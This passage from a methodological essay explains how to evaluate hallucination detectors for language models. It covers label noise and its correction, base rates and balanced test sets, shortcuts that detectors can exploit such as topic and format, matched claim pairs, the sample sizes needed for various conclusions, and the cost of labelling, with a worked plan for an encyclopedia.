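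Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion about the Rogan–Gladen correction in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. Even when half of the answers are right, a judge that recognises right and wrong answers equally well must be correct more than about 85% of the time before the correction can beat human labels alone. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, was good enough, but GPT-4.1-mini did meet the condition on AlpacaEval, another benchmark.

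The correction is still much better than reporting the judge's raw results. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones. With 1,000 test answers, intervals based on the raw results almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few values where the judge's two kinds of error canceled out. Intervals corrected with 200 human labels contained it about 95% of the time. In one of their examples, narrowing the interval to less than 10 percentage points also took about 200 labels.

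They prefer the Rogan–Gladen correction to PPI because it doesn't require the human-labelled sample to have the same share of wrong answers as the test data. For example, an evaluator might reuse a labelled set in which half of the claims are false to correct results for a text in which only 10% are. Rogan–Gladen would still work if the labeller's recall and false-alarm rate stayed the same, but PPI would be biased. Drawing a fresh random sample from the text itself avoids both problems, because the evaluator doesn't have to assume that the share of false claims or the labeller's error rates carry over from other data.

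### The effect on AUROC

Label errors also limit the AUROC a detector can reach. Suppose 300 of 1,000 entities are false and the labeller errs at the rates found in the audit. It labels 242 of the false entities and 111 of the sound ones as hallucinated. About 31% of the entities labelled hallucinated are then sound, and about 9% of those labelled supported are false.

*Noise-tolerant fair classification* (2019) describes mislabelled classes in this way, as mixtures of the true ones. If the label errors have nothing to do with the detector's scores, apart from whether an entity is really false, the measured AUROC follows directly:

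measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5) × (1 − *a* − *b*)

Here *a* is the share of correct entities among those labelled hallucinated, and *b* is the share of false entities among those labelled supported. A perfect detector would have a measured AUROC of only about 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.80.

Errors of this kind shrink the differences between detectors but don't change their order, because a higher true AUROC always gives a higher measured one. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019), crediting work from 2015, reports the related result that training a model to maximise AUROC on corrupted labels leads to the same best scores as training it on clean ones.

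But Obeso and colleagues' best classifier had an AUROC of 0.90 on long responses, which is above 0.80. Reversing the formula gives it a true AUROC of 1.17, which is impossible, so at least one assumption must be wrong.

Part of the gap arises because the classifier was scored only on entities that Claude had picked out. In the audit, the errors Claude missed were in entities it had not picked out, so such errors would be left out of the test instead of being counted as supported entities. That raises the limit to about 0.84. The limit would also be higher if more of the entities were false, reaching about 0.92 if half were. Claude may also make fewer mistakes on the real responses than on the altered Wikipedia passages.

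The classifier may also make the same mistakes as Claude. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes label errors that correlate with a detector's scores from independent ones. The errors could correlate here because Claude had instructions to be sceptical of obscure details, and anything it couldn't verify counted as hallucinated, probably including true details like Varnholm's teaching post. A classifier trained on thousands of such labels could learn to give obscure details a high risk score whether or not they are true. A test with labels from the same source would count each of these false alarms as correct.

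A detector that reproduced Claude's labels exactly would have a measured AUROC of 1, but its AUROC against the truth would be about 0.82 at the error rates from the audit.

Obeso and colleagues also tested two of their classifiers on 224 responses with labels from a second model, Claude Opus 4. The AUROCs rose slightly, from 0.910 to 0.923 and from 0.933 to 0.941, so the results don't depend on errors peculiar to one labeller. But both labelling models come from the same company and use web search, so they may fail to verify the same obscure facts. Human labels for a random sample of the test entities would be better evidence. Shared errors would be a minor problem if the classifier's AUROC against those labels stayed near 0.90, but if it fell towards 0.80, much of the classifier's apparent performance would come from predicting what Claude can't verify.

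## What a balanced evaluation has to balance

A test with correct labels can still give misleading scores if it contains the wrong mix of claims. "Balanced" usually means that a test set has as many hallucinated claims as supported ones. It can also mean that the two groups are alike in everything else that could explain the scores, such as topic, length and how famous the subject is. If a set contains 200 fabricated claims about obscure cartographers and 200 true claims about Marie Curie, a detector could get a perfect AUROC just by recognising Curie's name.

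### Equal numbers of hallucinated and supported claims

Using equal numbers of true and false claims helps keep the margin of error small for a fixed amount of labelling. The table shows the 95% margin of error in measured AUROC for a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80, calculated with Hanley and McNeil's formula for 400 independent claims.

| Hallucinated claims | Supported claims | Margin |
|---|---|---|
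| 200 | 200 | ±0.04 |
| 100 | 300 | ±0.06 |
| 40 | 360 | ±0.08 |
| 20 | 380 | ±0.12 |

If 5% of a chatbot's claims are hallucinated, 400 random claims will include about 20 hallucinated ones, as in the last row. At that rate, an evaluator would have to label about 3,000 random claims to get a margin of ±0.04. Having more hallucinated claims also improves the estimate of recall. Catching 160 of 200 hallucinated claims gives a Wilson interval from 74% to 85%, while catching 16 of 20 gives one from 58% to 92%. An evaluator who cares mainly about false alarms should label more supported claims instead.

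The drawback is that some results from a balanced set don't apply to ordinary text. Suppose a detector has a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. In 10,000 claims, it would produce these flags:

| Base rate | Hallucinated claims caught | Supported claims flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000 | 500 | 89% |
| 5% | 400 | 950 | 30% |
| 1% | 80 | 990 | 7% |

The detector is equally good in all three rows. But a company that saw 89% precision in a balanced test and then used the detector on text with a 1% base rate would find that 12 out of 13 flags were wrong.

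Calibrated probabilities also depend on the base rate. Suppose an evaluator calibrates a detector on a balanced set, so that 70% of the claims with a score of 0.7 are hallucinated. The odds that such a claim is hallucinated are 7 to 3. At a base rate of 5%, there are 19 supported claims for every hallucinated one, which divides the odds by 19 and lowers the probability to about 11%. An app that still showed "70% likely to be made up" would greatly overstate the risk. AUROC doesn't change with the base rate, provided that the kinds of hallucinated and supported claims stay the same.

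### Lift and its ceiling

Lift, another common measure, depends on the base rate in a less obvious way. It is the error rate among the answers scored riskiest divided by the error rate among all answers. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report lift in *HaluNet* for a detector that combines token probabilities, entropy and hidden states into one score for a short answer.

Three people labeled 300 answers to questions from SQuAD, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. The set was balanced across the three sources and, within each source, across an automatic judge's labels. Dropping 16 ambiguous answers left 284, of which about 47% were wrong. In the riskiest fifth, 55 of 57 answers (96.5%) were wrong, a lift of 2.06 over the overall rate.

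The lift of 2.06 is close to the highest any detector could have scored. If every answer in the riskiest fifth had been wrong, the lift would have been 1/0.47, or about 2.14. On the TriviaQA part of the set, the riskiest fifth contained no correct answers, so the detector reached the maximum possible lift of 2.00.

The detector's results on larger test sets look very different. In the last three rows of the table, the models had a supporting passage to read, and an automatic judge provided the labels. The final column is calculated from the lift and the overall error rate.

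| Test set | Overall error rate | Lift | Highest possible lift | Errors in the riskiest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-labelled answers | 47% | 2.06 | 2.14 | 96.5% |
| SQuAD, Llama-3-8B | 17% | 2.87 | 5 | 49% |
| TriviaQA, Llama-3-8B | 10% | 3.86 | 5 | 39% |
| SQuAD, Qwen3-14B | 9% | 2.86 | 5 | 25% |

The human-labelled set has the lowest lift and by far the highest share of errors in the riskiest fifth. Someone who used the detector on Qwen3-14B's SQuAD answers and expected 96.5% of the riskiest fifth to be wrong would find that only a quarter were. Because the error rate there is 9%, errors would make up less than half of that fifth even with a perfect detector.

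### Reweighting a balanced set

An evaluator who knows the natural base rate can correct for the artificial one by giving each claim a weight:

weight = group's share of natural text / group's share of the test set

Suppose the ten-claim example should represent text in which 5% of claims are fabricated. Each fabricated claim gets a weight of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, and each supported claim gets 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags four fabricated claims, with a total weight of 0.4, and one supported claim, with a weight of 1.9. The reweighted precision is 0.4/2.3, or about 17%, down from 80% without the weights.

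That 17% depends almost entirely on one false alarm. The interval for the false-alarm rate in this example ran from 4% to 62%, so even if recall were known to be exactly 80%, precision at a 5% base rate could be anywhere from about 6% to just over 50%. Reweighting therefore needs plenty of supported claims, because each one represents many others.

Reweighting also assumes that the claims in each half of the test set resemble those in natural text. If an evaluator fills the hallucinated half with invented court cases, the reweighted precision applies to text whose only errors are invented court cases.

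One way to meet this condition is to start with natural text and check some claims at a higher rate than others. Suppose an automatic judge flags 120 of 2,000 claims, and people check all 120 plus a random tenth of the other 1,880. They find 80 hallucinated claims among the flagged ones and three among the 188 others. Each of those three represents ten hallucinated claims, so the estimated total is 80 + 30 = 110, or 5.5%. They find 83 hallucinated claims in 308 checks, compared with about 17 expected if they had chosen all 308 at random. But the estimate of how many the judge missed is based on only three claims, so the true total could be anywhere from about 90 to 166.

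### A separate natural sample

A random sample of ordinary text provides the base rate needed for reweighting and shows what real errors look like. *HalluPeer* (2026) describes such a sample of scientific peer reviews. Two experts compared 1,161 real reviews from the NeurIPS 2024 conference with the papers under review and found 20 hallucinations, a rate of 1.7%. They did not see any detector's output, so the sample can include errors that every detector misses.

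On these reviews, a detector with 80% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate would catch 16 of the 20 hallucinations and wrongly flag about 114 other reviews. The sample is large enough to measure the false-alarm rate to within about two percentage points, but 20 hallucinations are too few to estimate recall precisely. A balanced set can give a much more precise estimate of recall, as long as its errors are realistic.

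### Scores that recognise the domain

A test set with roughly equal numbers of hallucinated and non-hallucinated answers can still be badly unbalanced within the datasets it draws on. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested six detectors on 600 answers from four small models (1.5 to 3 billion parameters). About 56% of the answers were hallucinated overall, but the rate was 93% on TruthfulQA, 74% on Natural Questions and only 2.5% on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

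Cherif's best detector, which had each model rate its own claims, had an AUROC of 0.688 across all 600 answers. A score based only on which dataset a question came from would have had an AUROC of about 0.91. The detector doesn't seem to have relied on differences between datasets, because its AUROC was slightly higher within TruthfulQA and ARC-Challenge than overall. But a detector with an overall AUROC of 0.85 would have looked far better, even if its scores gave no information about individual answers beyond which dataset they came from.

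Other measures can be just as misleading. Cherif tuned thresholds on TruthfulQA to maximise F1, which averaged 0.85 across the six detectors on TruthfulQA and 0.06 on ARC-Challenge. Flagging every answer would have given 0.96 and 0.05, so the difference between the two datasets mostly reflects how many hallucinations each contains.

The rates come from small models and automatic labels, and one model produced all five hallucinations on ARC-Challenge. Larger models would have different rates, but a pooled AUROC would have the same weakness wherever rates differ this much between datasets.

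The ten-claim example shows how to check for the problem. Suppose the claims cover two topics:

| Topic | Fabricated | Supported |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.65 |
| Geography | 0.3 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.15, 0.1 |

The overall AUROC is still 0.88, but scoring every legal claim 1 and every geographical claim 0 would reach 0.80 using only the topic. To remove the effect of topic, an evaluator can count only pairs in which both claims have the same topic. Law and geography each have four such pairs, and the detector ranks three correctly in each, so its AUROC within topics is 6/8 = 0.75.

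### The RAGTruth reanalysis

A domain shortcut of this kind may explain much of the success of some published detectors. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) reanalysed results on RAGTruth, a collection of 17,790 human-labelled responses from six models. The models had to answer questions from supplied passages, summarise news articles or describe a business from structured data. In one description, a model wrote that a restaurant had free WiFi, although the restaurant's data listed no WiFi.

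ReDeEP, a leading detector on this collection, measures how much a model attends to the supplied text and how strongly its stored knowledge changes the output. Little attention to the text and a strong influence from stored knowledge both raise the risk score. Its creators had reported only an overall result. Dubanowska and colleagues broke it down by task. These are the figures for Llama-2-7B:

| Task | Hallucination rate | ReDeEP's AUROC |
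|---|---|---|
| Business descriptions | 86% | 0.40 |
| Question answering | 52% | 0.64 |
| Summaries | 46% | 0.58 |
| All tasks together | | 0.73 |

The overall AUROC is higher than the AUROC for any single task, and on business descriptions the detector did worse than guessing. Dubanowska and colleagues then tried a rule that flags every business description and nothing else. Its AUROC was 0.71, compared with 0.73 and 0.75 for two versions of ReDeEP and 0.70 for SAPLMA, an activation classifier. For Llama-2-13B, the rule scored 0.81 and both versions of ReDeEP scored 0.82.

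Detectors that use a model's internals can easily identify which task a prompt belongs to. The prompts for business descriptions contain data in JSON format, and a simple classifier trained on Llama-2-7B's activations could tell them from the others perfectly. This doesn't prove that ReDeEP uses the format, but its drop in performance within tasks is hard to explain otherwise. Some real signal remained within the three tasks, where a logistic regression on the activations had an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.69, compared with 0.80 overall.

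Little of that signal carried over to other data. Four detectors trained on RAGTruth had AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.55 on SQuAD, where the models also had to answer from a passage. A logistic regression trained on SQuAD reached 0.69, so the SQuAD answers could be classified better than chance. The labels may explain part of the failure, because people labelled RAGTruth and a language model labelled the SQuAD answers.

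Detectors don't always drop to near-random performance on new data. Obeso and colleagues' classifiers lost less than 0.05 when they moved from long responses to short answers. Tong and colleagues found that a detector trained on TriviaQA worked reasonably well on SQuAD for Llama-3-8B but poorly for Qwen3-14B. Dubanowska and colleagues recommend training or tuning every detector on one dataset and testing it on another, comparing it with naive rules based on features of the data, and reporting results for each task.

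### Scores that respond to something else

The format of a benchmark can also reveal which answers are hallucinated. Some benchmarks put the answer in the prompt and record the model's internal states as it processes the text, while others have the model write the answer. *PARALLAX* (2026) compares detectors with a baseline that uses only the text. When the answer was in the prompt, the baseline had an AUROC between 0.69 and 0.98, so a detector could do well there without any information from the model's internals. On answers the model wrote, the baseline was at chance. Answer length is another shortcut that a detector could use.

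A detector may also respond to a broader property than falsehood. A researcher trained an activation classifier to tell facts from lies in text by Mistral-7B. The classifier detected lies the model told on request and many made-up answers to unanswerable questions, such as one about the ingredients of a "Grinmoss Potion". But it also reacted to short stories, correct Python code and correct arithmetic. A sum about "qubiots" triggered it more than the same sum about dollars, and it tended to react when the correct answer to a question was no.

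The classifier may have learned to recognise any text that wasn't a recalled fact. It would then score very well on a test set containing only well-known facts and fabrications, because every claim that wasn't a recalled fact would be false. Adding stories to its training data reduced the false alarms on fiction but not those on reasoning. A test set for a general-use detector therefore needs many kinds of harmless text, including calculations, code and negative statements that are true.

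### Building matched sets

The simplest way to remove a known shortcut is to balance the labels within each group. When Llama-3-8B answered SQuAD questions, the hallucination rate was 82% without the supporting passage and 17% with it. If an evaluator pooled equal numbers of both kinds of answer, a score that only checked whether the passage was missing would have an AUROC of about 0.83. In Tong and colleagues' human-labelled set, which they balanced within each source, the error rates were 50.5% without a passage and 39.1% with one, so the same score would have an AUROC of about 0.55.

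For factual claims, the groups should include subjects and statements that tempt a detector to use different shortcuts:

| Group | Hallucinated claim | Supported partner |
|---|---|---|
| Famous subject | Marie Curie was born in Kraków | Marie Curie was born in Warsaw |
| Obscure subject | Tilda Varnholm was born in Luleå | Tilda Varnholm was born in Umeå |
| Invented subject | The Halvard Medal was first awarded in 1921 | A true first date for an equally obscure real medal |
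| False premise | Marie Curie turned down her second Nobel Prize | Jean-Paul Sartre turned down his Nobel Prize |
| Surprising truth | Cleopatra lived closer in time to the building of the Great Pyramid than to the Moon landing | Cleopatra lived closer in time to the Moon landing than to the building of the Great Pyramid |

A detector that judges claims by how familiar the name is will miss the error about Curie's birthplace and flag the true claim about Varnholm's. The false premise might come from a question such as "Why did Marie Curie turn down her second Nobel Prize?", which a model may answer without correcting the premise. Sartre did turn his down, so a detector that flags every claim about refusing a prize will be wrong about him. A detector that flags anything surprising will wrongly flag the true claim about Cleopatra.

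Almost any specific claim about an invented subject, such as the Halvard Medal, is false, so a detector can succeed on these claims just by recognising invented names. Comparing them with true claims about equally obscure real medals shows whether the detector can do more than that. Evaluators should also report results for invented subjects separately, because results from HalluHard's short questions suggest that models invent details more often about real but obscure things than about invented ones.

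The two claims in each pair should also be similar in length and specificity. "Born in 1891" is more likely to be wrong than "born in the nineteenth century", so a score that only counted digits would do well if the false claims contained more exact dates.

Editing a true claim is the easiest way to make a pair, but then the model didn't produce the error. An evaluator can instead build pairs from a model's own answers:

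1. Choose many subjects of one kind, such as cartographers, and group them by how many web pages mention them.
2. Ask the model the same questions about each subject, in the same format.
3. Split the answers into claims and label them.
4. Pair each hallucinated claim with a supported one from the same group that answers the same question with similar length and precision.
5. Set aside the claims that have no partner, and report how many there are.

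When each hallucinated claim is paired with a supported one, the share of pairs in which the hallucinated claim gets the higher score is easy to interpret, because guessing would give 50%. But getting enough pairs can take a lot of work. If 2% of a model's claims about famous cartographers are false, 25 pairs require about 1,250 claims. If 60% of its claims about obscure cartographers are false, about 63 claims are enough, and the number of pairs is limited by the 40% that are supported.

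Some errors are common because the wrong answer fits a pattern in the training data. If most Swedish cartographers in that data came from Luleå, a model might confidently give Luleå as Varnholm's birthplace. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) tests such errors using artificial data with deliberately misleading correlations. Neither confidence-based detectors nor activation classifiers detected the resulting hallucinations, and larger models still produced them. A matched set should therefore include both people who fit the usual pattern and people who don't.

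The errors in a test set also need a balanced mix of causes. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) divides hallucinations into four types, including errors from wrong knowledge, distracting context and unstable reasoning, and argues that different detectors suit different types. A test set whose errors are mostly of one type will therefore favour some detectors over others.

Matching removes useful information along with the shortcuts. Models make more mistakes about obscure people, so a score that rises with obscurity can help an editor decide what to check. But the editor usually knows the topic already and needs the detector to identify which claims about Varnholm are wrong. The AUROC on a natural sample measures how useful a score is for a particular kind of text, and the result on matched pairs shows how much of that usefulness comes from the claims themselves.

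### Constructed and natural errors

A carefully matched set is still artificial. *Mycelium* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of test data. Natural data comes from models doing their ordinary task. Semi-natural data contains genuine model errors made under conditions chosen to provoke them, such as withholding the text needed to answer a question. Synthetic data contains errors that someone created directly. A matched set is semi-natural if it is built from a model's own answers to selected questions, and synthetic if it contains edited claims.

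*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) uses synthetic errors because natural hallucinations are infrequent, unpredictable and expensive to label. An evaluator who inserts an error also knows where it is. But detectors that find inserted errors may not find natural ones, because a model's own mistakes may have different causes and leave different traces.

Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, make this objection to benchmarks such as HaluEval, whose creators told ChatGPT to write plausible but false answers. Their alternative, AuthenHallu, uses real conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of one million chats from 2023. They hand-labelled 800 pairs, each a user's message and a model's response, and found hallucinations in 251 (31.4%). The rate was 60% for mathematics and for questions about dates.

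They then asked six language models to detect the hallucinations. The best F1 was about 64%, compared with 48% for flagging everything. The human annotators' labels had an average F1 of only 74% when compared with one another. Ren and colleagues didn't run the same detectors on artificial errors under matching conditions, so the result doesn't show that natural errors are harder to detect. The objection to artificial errors is plausible, and the text-only baseline in *PARALLAX* shows that a benchmark's construction can create shortcuts, but AuthenHallu doesn't measure how much artificial errors distort a detector's results.

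A sample of real conversations may not be representative either. Ren and colleagues kept only English conversations with exactly two exchanges and excluded topics that mainly involved stories or code. They grouped the rest by topic and took the conversations closest to the centre of each group, which favours typical questions over unusual ones. The conversations also involve 25 models from 2023, whose errors may differ from those of current models.

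The definition of hallucination is also broad. Of the 251 cases, 157 conflicted with facts, 85 with the user's message and nine with the conversation. One response counted as a hallucination because the user had asked how to make amphetamines and the model described the drug instead. For a detector of false factual claims, the relevant rate is closer to 157 out of 800, or about 20%.

An evaluator can measure the difference by testing one detector on several kinds of data from the same starting material. *OptArgus* (2026) uses this design for errors in mathematical models that language models write for planning problems. It starts with 484 verified examples and has separate tests for clean examples, examples with one inserted error, and 6,292 natural outputs that experts labelled. The clean examples reveal false alarms, and the inserted errors show whether a detector can locate a known mistake.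 The natural outputs may contain several errors, so a detector that handles single inserted errors well could still fail on them.

The same design would work for factual claims. An evaluator could take verified biographies of cartographers, insert errors into some of them, and ask a chatbot to write its own biographies of the same people. Suppose that, at a 10% false-alarm rate, the detector caught 90% of the inserted errors and 50% of the chatbot's own. The evaluator should then expect it to miss about half of the errors in similar biographies by that chatbot.

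## How large an evaluation each conclusion needs

One verified fabrication is enough to prove that a chatbot sometimes fabricates, but checking whether a detector's scores can be read as probabilities takes about a thousand labelled claims. The table shows how many independent claims are needed to support some common conclusions at 95% confidence.

| Conclusion | Independent claims | Arithmetic |
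|---|---|---|
| The chatbot sometimes fabricates | 1 verified fabrication | None |
| About 30% of its claims are hallucinated, to within 5 points | 323 | 1.96² × 0.3 × 0.7 / 0.05² |
| Fewer than 1% of its claims are hallucinated | 299, with no hallucinations | ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 |
| A detector's AUROC is about 0.80, to within 0.09 | 50 hallucinated, 50 supported | 1.96 × standard error of 0.0445 |
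| A detector's AUROC is about 0.80, to within 0.04 | 200 hallucinated, 200 supported | 1.96 × standard error of 0.0221 |
| One detector is 85% accurate and another 80%, on the same claims | About 460 | (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.15 − 0.05²) / 0.05² |
| A detector is calibrated to within 10 points in each of ten bins | About 960 | 10 × 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.1² |

The 299 claims are enough only if none of them is hallucinated, so even a chatbot with a true hallucination rate of 0.1% would pass only 74% of the time. If the evaluator decides in advance to tolerate one hallucination, the test needs 473 claims, and the same chatbot would pass 92% of the time. The same numbers apply to a detector's false-alarm rate, provided all the claims tested are supported.

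### Two detectors on the same claims

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. When two detectors judge the same claims, the number of claims needed is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*d* − δ²) / δ²

Here δ is the difference in accuracy, and *d* is the share of claims on which exactly one detector is right. The 1.96 limits false positives to 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. Each claim counts as +1 if only the first detector is right, −1 if only the second is right, and 0 otherwise. The variance of these values is *d* − δ².

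Suppose the first detector alone is right on 10% of claims and the second alone is right on 5%. Then *d* is 0.15, δ is 0.05 and *n* is about 460. The evaluator has to estimate *d* in advance, and a bad estimate can make *n* much too small or too large. Detectors that are 85% and 80% accurate could disagree on anywhere from 5% to 35% of claims, so the evaluation could need anywhere from about 150 to 1,090 claims.

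If each detector judged a separate set of claims, the evaluator would need about 900 claims per detector, or 1,800 labels in total. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* found a similar advantage for paired tests in 40 comparisons of language models, where the unpaired formula required 2.15 times as many questions in the median case. The paper also tested the paired formula on three real comparisons. At the sample sizes the formula gave, 80% to 83% of simulated tests detected the difference, close to the 80% target.

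Some common calculators can lead users to plan a test half as large as it should be. They give the number of items per group for an unpaired comparison, which a user may then multiply by one minus the correlation between the two systems' results. For accuracies of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.3, this gives 515 items instead of the correct 1,028.

A stricter significance threshold also requires more claims. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark in twelve languages, uses a 1% false positive rate and approximates the smallest detectable difference as 3.42 × √(*d*/*n*). By that standard, comparing the 85% and 80% detectors takes about 700 claims. Smaller differences require even more, and in Miller's worked example, detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions.

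### Ten calibration bins

To check calibration, an evaluator estimates the share of hallucinated claims in each bin. The margin of error is largest when that share is 50%, and reducing it to 10 points then takes 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.1² ≈ 96 claims per bin, or about 960 for ten bins.

This assumes that the scores are spread evenly across the bins. If only 4% of claims score between 0.5 and 0.6, an evaluator would have to label about 2,400 random claims to get 96 in that bin. Setting the bin edges so that each bin holds a tenth of the claims avoids the extra labeling, but some bins may then cover a wide range of scores.

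The 95% confidence also applies to each bin separately. The chance that all ten estimates are within their margins is about 0.95¹⁰, or 60%. Raising it to 95% would take about 197 claims per bin, or 1,970 in total. If an app shows only one warning, such as "70% likely to be made up", about 81 claims with that score are enough to check it to within 10 percentage points.

### Converting claims into answers

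All these numbers are for independent claims, so an evaluator who takes several claims from each answer has to multiply them by the design effect. With 20 claims per answer and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 2.9, and the 323 claims become about 940 from 47 answers. Taking fewer claims from each answer reduces the labelling:

| Claims per answer | Design effect | Answers | Claims to label |
|---|---|---|---|
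| 1 | 1.0 | 323 | 323 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 91 | 455 |
| 20 | 2.9 | 47 | 940 |

Labelling claims takes people longer than generating answers takes a chatbot, so it is usually better to label a few random claims from each of many answers. The saving in labelling work is somewhat smaller than the table indicates, because the labeller has to read each new answer for context.

Clustering can have a much larger effect on a comparison. *Resolution Diagnostics* compared two models that were next to each other in the MMLU-Pro benchmark ranking, 6.6 points apart. Detecting that gap would take 432 questions if they were independent, but 13,621 after correcting for clustering by subject, because the gap came mainly from a few subjects. The larger number matters for judging whether the better model would also win on new subjects.

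### Conclusions about subgroups

A separate conclusion for each subgroup requires the full number of claims in each subgroup. Estimating the hallucination rate to within 5 points for law, medicine, history and geography takes up to 1,292 claims, or 323 per subject, if the rates are near 30%. *PolyRoute* has 322 test items but only about 26 per language. If two systems disagree on a quarter of those 26, the test can reliably detect only a gap of about 34 points or more, so the benchmark doesn't reliably rank systems within each language.

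The number of hallucinated claims in a subgroup usually limits what an evaluation can show about it. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, collected 1,913 claims from language models' answers to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. The evidence refuted 250 of them, but only 70 of those directly answered the question, and only eight were irrelevant to it. The 70 are enough to estimate a detector's AUROC on direct answers to within about 0.09, but eight are far too few to do the same for irrelevant claims.

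### One evaluation from start to finish

Suppose an online encyclopedia wants a chatbot to draft biographies of little-known people and a detector to hold back risky claims for an editor to review. The team first writes down its decision rule, which is to use the detector if the whole 95% interval for recall is above 70% and the whole 95% interval for the false-alarm rate is below 10%. If either interval crosses its limit, the result is inconclusive.

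The team expects about 30% of the claims to be hallucinated and plans to label 2,040 claims:

| Stage | Claims | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 300 | Find bugs, estimate ρ, set the threshold |
| Natural sample | 900 | Measure the hallucination rate, recall and false alarms |
| Matched set | 500, to obtain 200 pairs | Check that the detector does more than recognise topics |
| New domain | 170 | Test the detector on claims about court cases |
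| New model | 170 | Test it on biographies by another chatbot |

In the pilot, the team labels ten claims from each of 30 answers. Some problems appear only when people start labelling. In Niwa and colleagues' pilot, for example, annotators needed sources that were missing from the approved list, so the researchers added company websites and sites that Wikipedia often cites.

Even 300 claims give only a rough estimate of ρ. If the true value is 0.1, the estimate could plausibly be from about 0.01 to 0.19, so the team should check that its plan still works at the upper end. The team must also keep the people in the pilot out of the main test. Qiu first separated pilot and evaluation data by template, but later found that most of the pilot's original questions also appeared in the evaluation data at another difficulty level.

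The team then uses the pilot claims to choose a threshold. After that, it doesn't change the detector, its instructions or the threshold.

For a natural sample, the team takes five random claims from each of 180 ordinary biographies. It can expect about 270 hallucinated and 630 supported claims, which are equivalent to roughly 190 and 450 independent claims if ρ is 0.1. If the detector had an observed recall of 80% (interval about 74% to 85%) and a false-alarm rate of 5% (about 3% to 7%), it would pass. If those were the true rates, it would pass only about 85% of the time, because the observed rates could be worse by chance.

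To build the **matched set**, the team writes extra questions about famous people, invented subjects and surprising truths, because the natural sample will contain few of them. It then pairs hallucinated claims with supported claims of similar topic, length and precision. The plan allows for 100 claims without a suitable match.

The labellers don't see the risk scores, and they record their evidence and the date for each claim. The date matters because some facts change. Niwa and colleagues judged that the answers to 46% of their questions change over time.

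A second person relabels 300 of the claims. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* used the same number for a set of 900 answers. Niwa and colleagues had only 50 claims relabelled. The two sets of labels agreed on whether the claim was true in 94% of cases, with a Wilson interval of 84% to 98%. The second labellers in that study saw the passage that the first had used, so they couldn't catch cases where the first had missed better evidence. The encyclopedia's second labeller should therefore search for evidence independently.

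The team compares the detector with two baselines on the same claims, one based only on length and the other only on the topic's hallucination rate in the pilot. The detector's lead over these baselines shows how much it adds beyond length and topic.

**New domain and new model.** For each of these tests, the team labels one claim from each of 170 answers. If 30% of the claims are hallucinated, the team can measure an AUROC near 0.80 to within about 0.08. That is precise enough to detect a fall to near-random performance, like the one Dubanowska and colleagues found on new data, but not a drop of 0.05. If only 10% of the claims about court cases are hallucinated, the margin grows to about 0.13 and the team needs to label more claims.

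The team publishes every planned result with its interval, including those for subgroups where the detector did badly. Miller recommends also giving the number of questions and independent sources next to each score. For a comparison with a baseline, he recommends reporting the difference and its own interval, because the two scores' intervals can overlap even when the detector and the baseline clearly differ on the same claims.

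### The cost of labelling

With 300 claims labelled twice, the plan requires 2,340 labels. The labelling time depends mostly on who finds the evidence. In *MUCH* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2025), each short factual question came with a Wikipedia page containing the answer, and people labelled about 350 claims an hour. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024), annotators took three to five minutes for a biographical paragraph with about 21 facts.

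Niwa and colleagues gave annotators up to ten pre-collected web pages for each claim, and the annotators took about three minutes per claim. In a trial for *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), annotators also had to extract the evidence from search results, and they took more than four hours on a document of about 20 sentences.

| Source | Time per item | Time for 2,340 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Dentan and colleagues | 10 seconds | 7 hours |
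| *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* | 9 to 14 seconds | 6 to 9 hours |
| Niwa and colleagues | 3 minutes | 117 hours |
| *Factcheck-Bench* | At least 12 minutes per sentence | At least 468 hours |

Three minutes per claim is a reasonable estimate for biographies of little-known people if someone collects the likely sources first. Niwa and colleagues paid about $2.50 per label. At that rate, the whole plan would cost about $5,850. Having three people label every claim, as they did, would raise the cost to about $15,300.

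Faster labelling can also be less reliable. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, two annotators agreed on only 74% to 85% of the facts, depending on which model wrote the text.

Automatic labels are much cheaper than human labels. Dentan and colleagues paid about $50 for two GPT models to label their whole dataset. But they discarded about a quarter of the answers, probably including many of the hardest, because the models disagreed on at least one claim. The encyclopedia would still need people to label a random sample in order to measure and correct the automatic labeller's errors.

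### Evaluations on a small budget

Three weeks of labelling may be too much for a small team, and a narrower conclusion doesn't need most of the plan. If the team only wants to know how well the detector ranks claims in one chatbot's biographies, it could label one claim from each of 170 answers in about eight and a half hours. With a hallucination rate near 30%, this would measure an AUROC of about 0.80 to within 0.08. This takes less time because it leaves out subgroups, new domains and new models, so the team couldn't draw conclusions about those.

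A team that only wants to know which of two detectors is more accurate can label just the claims on which the detectors disagree. For the detectors that are 85% and 80% accurate, that would be about 70 of the 460 claims in a test. This works only if both detectors' thresholds are already fixed, and it doesn't show how accurate either detector is.

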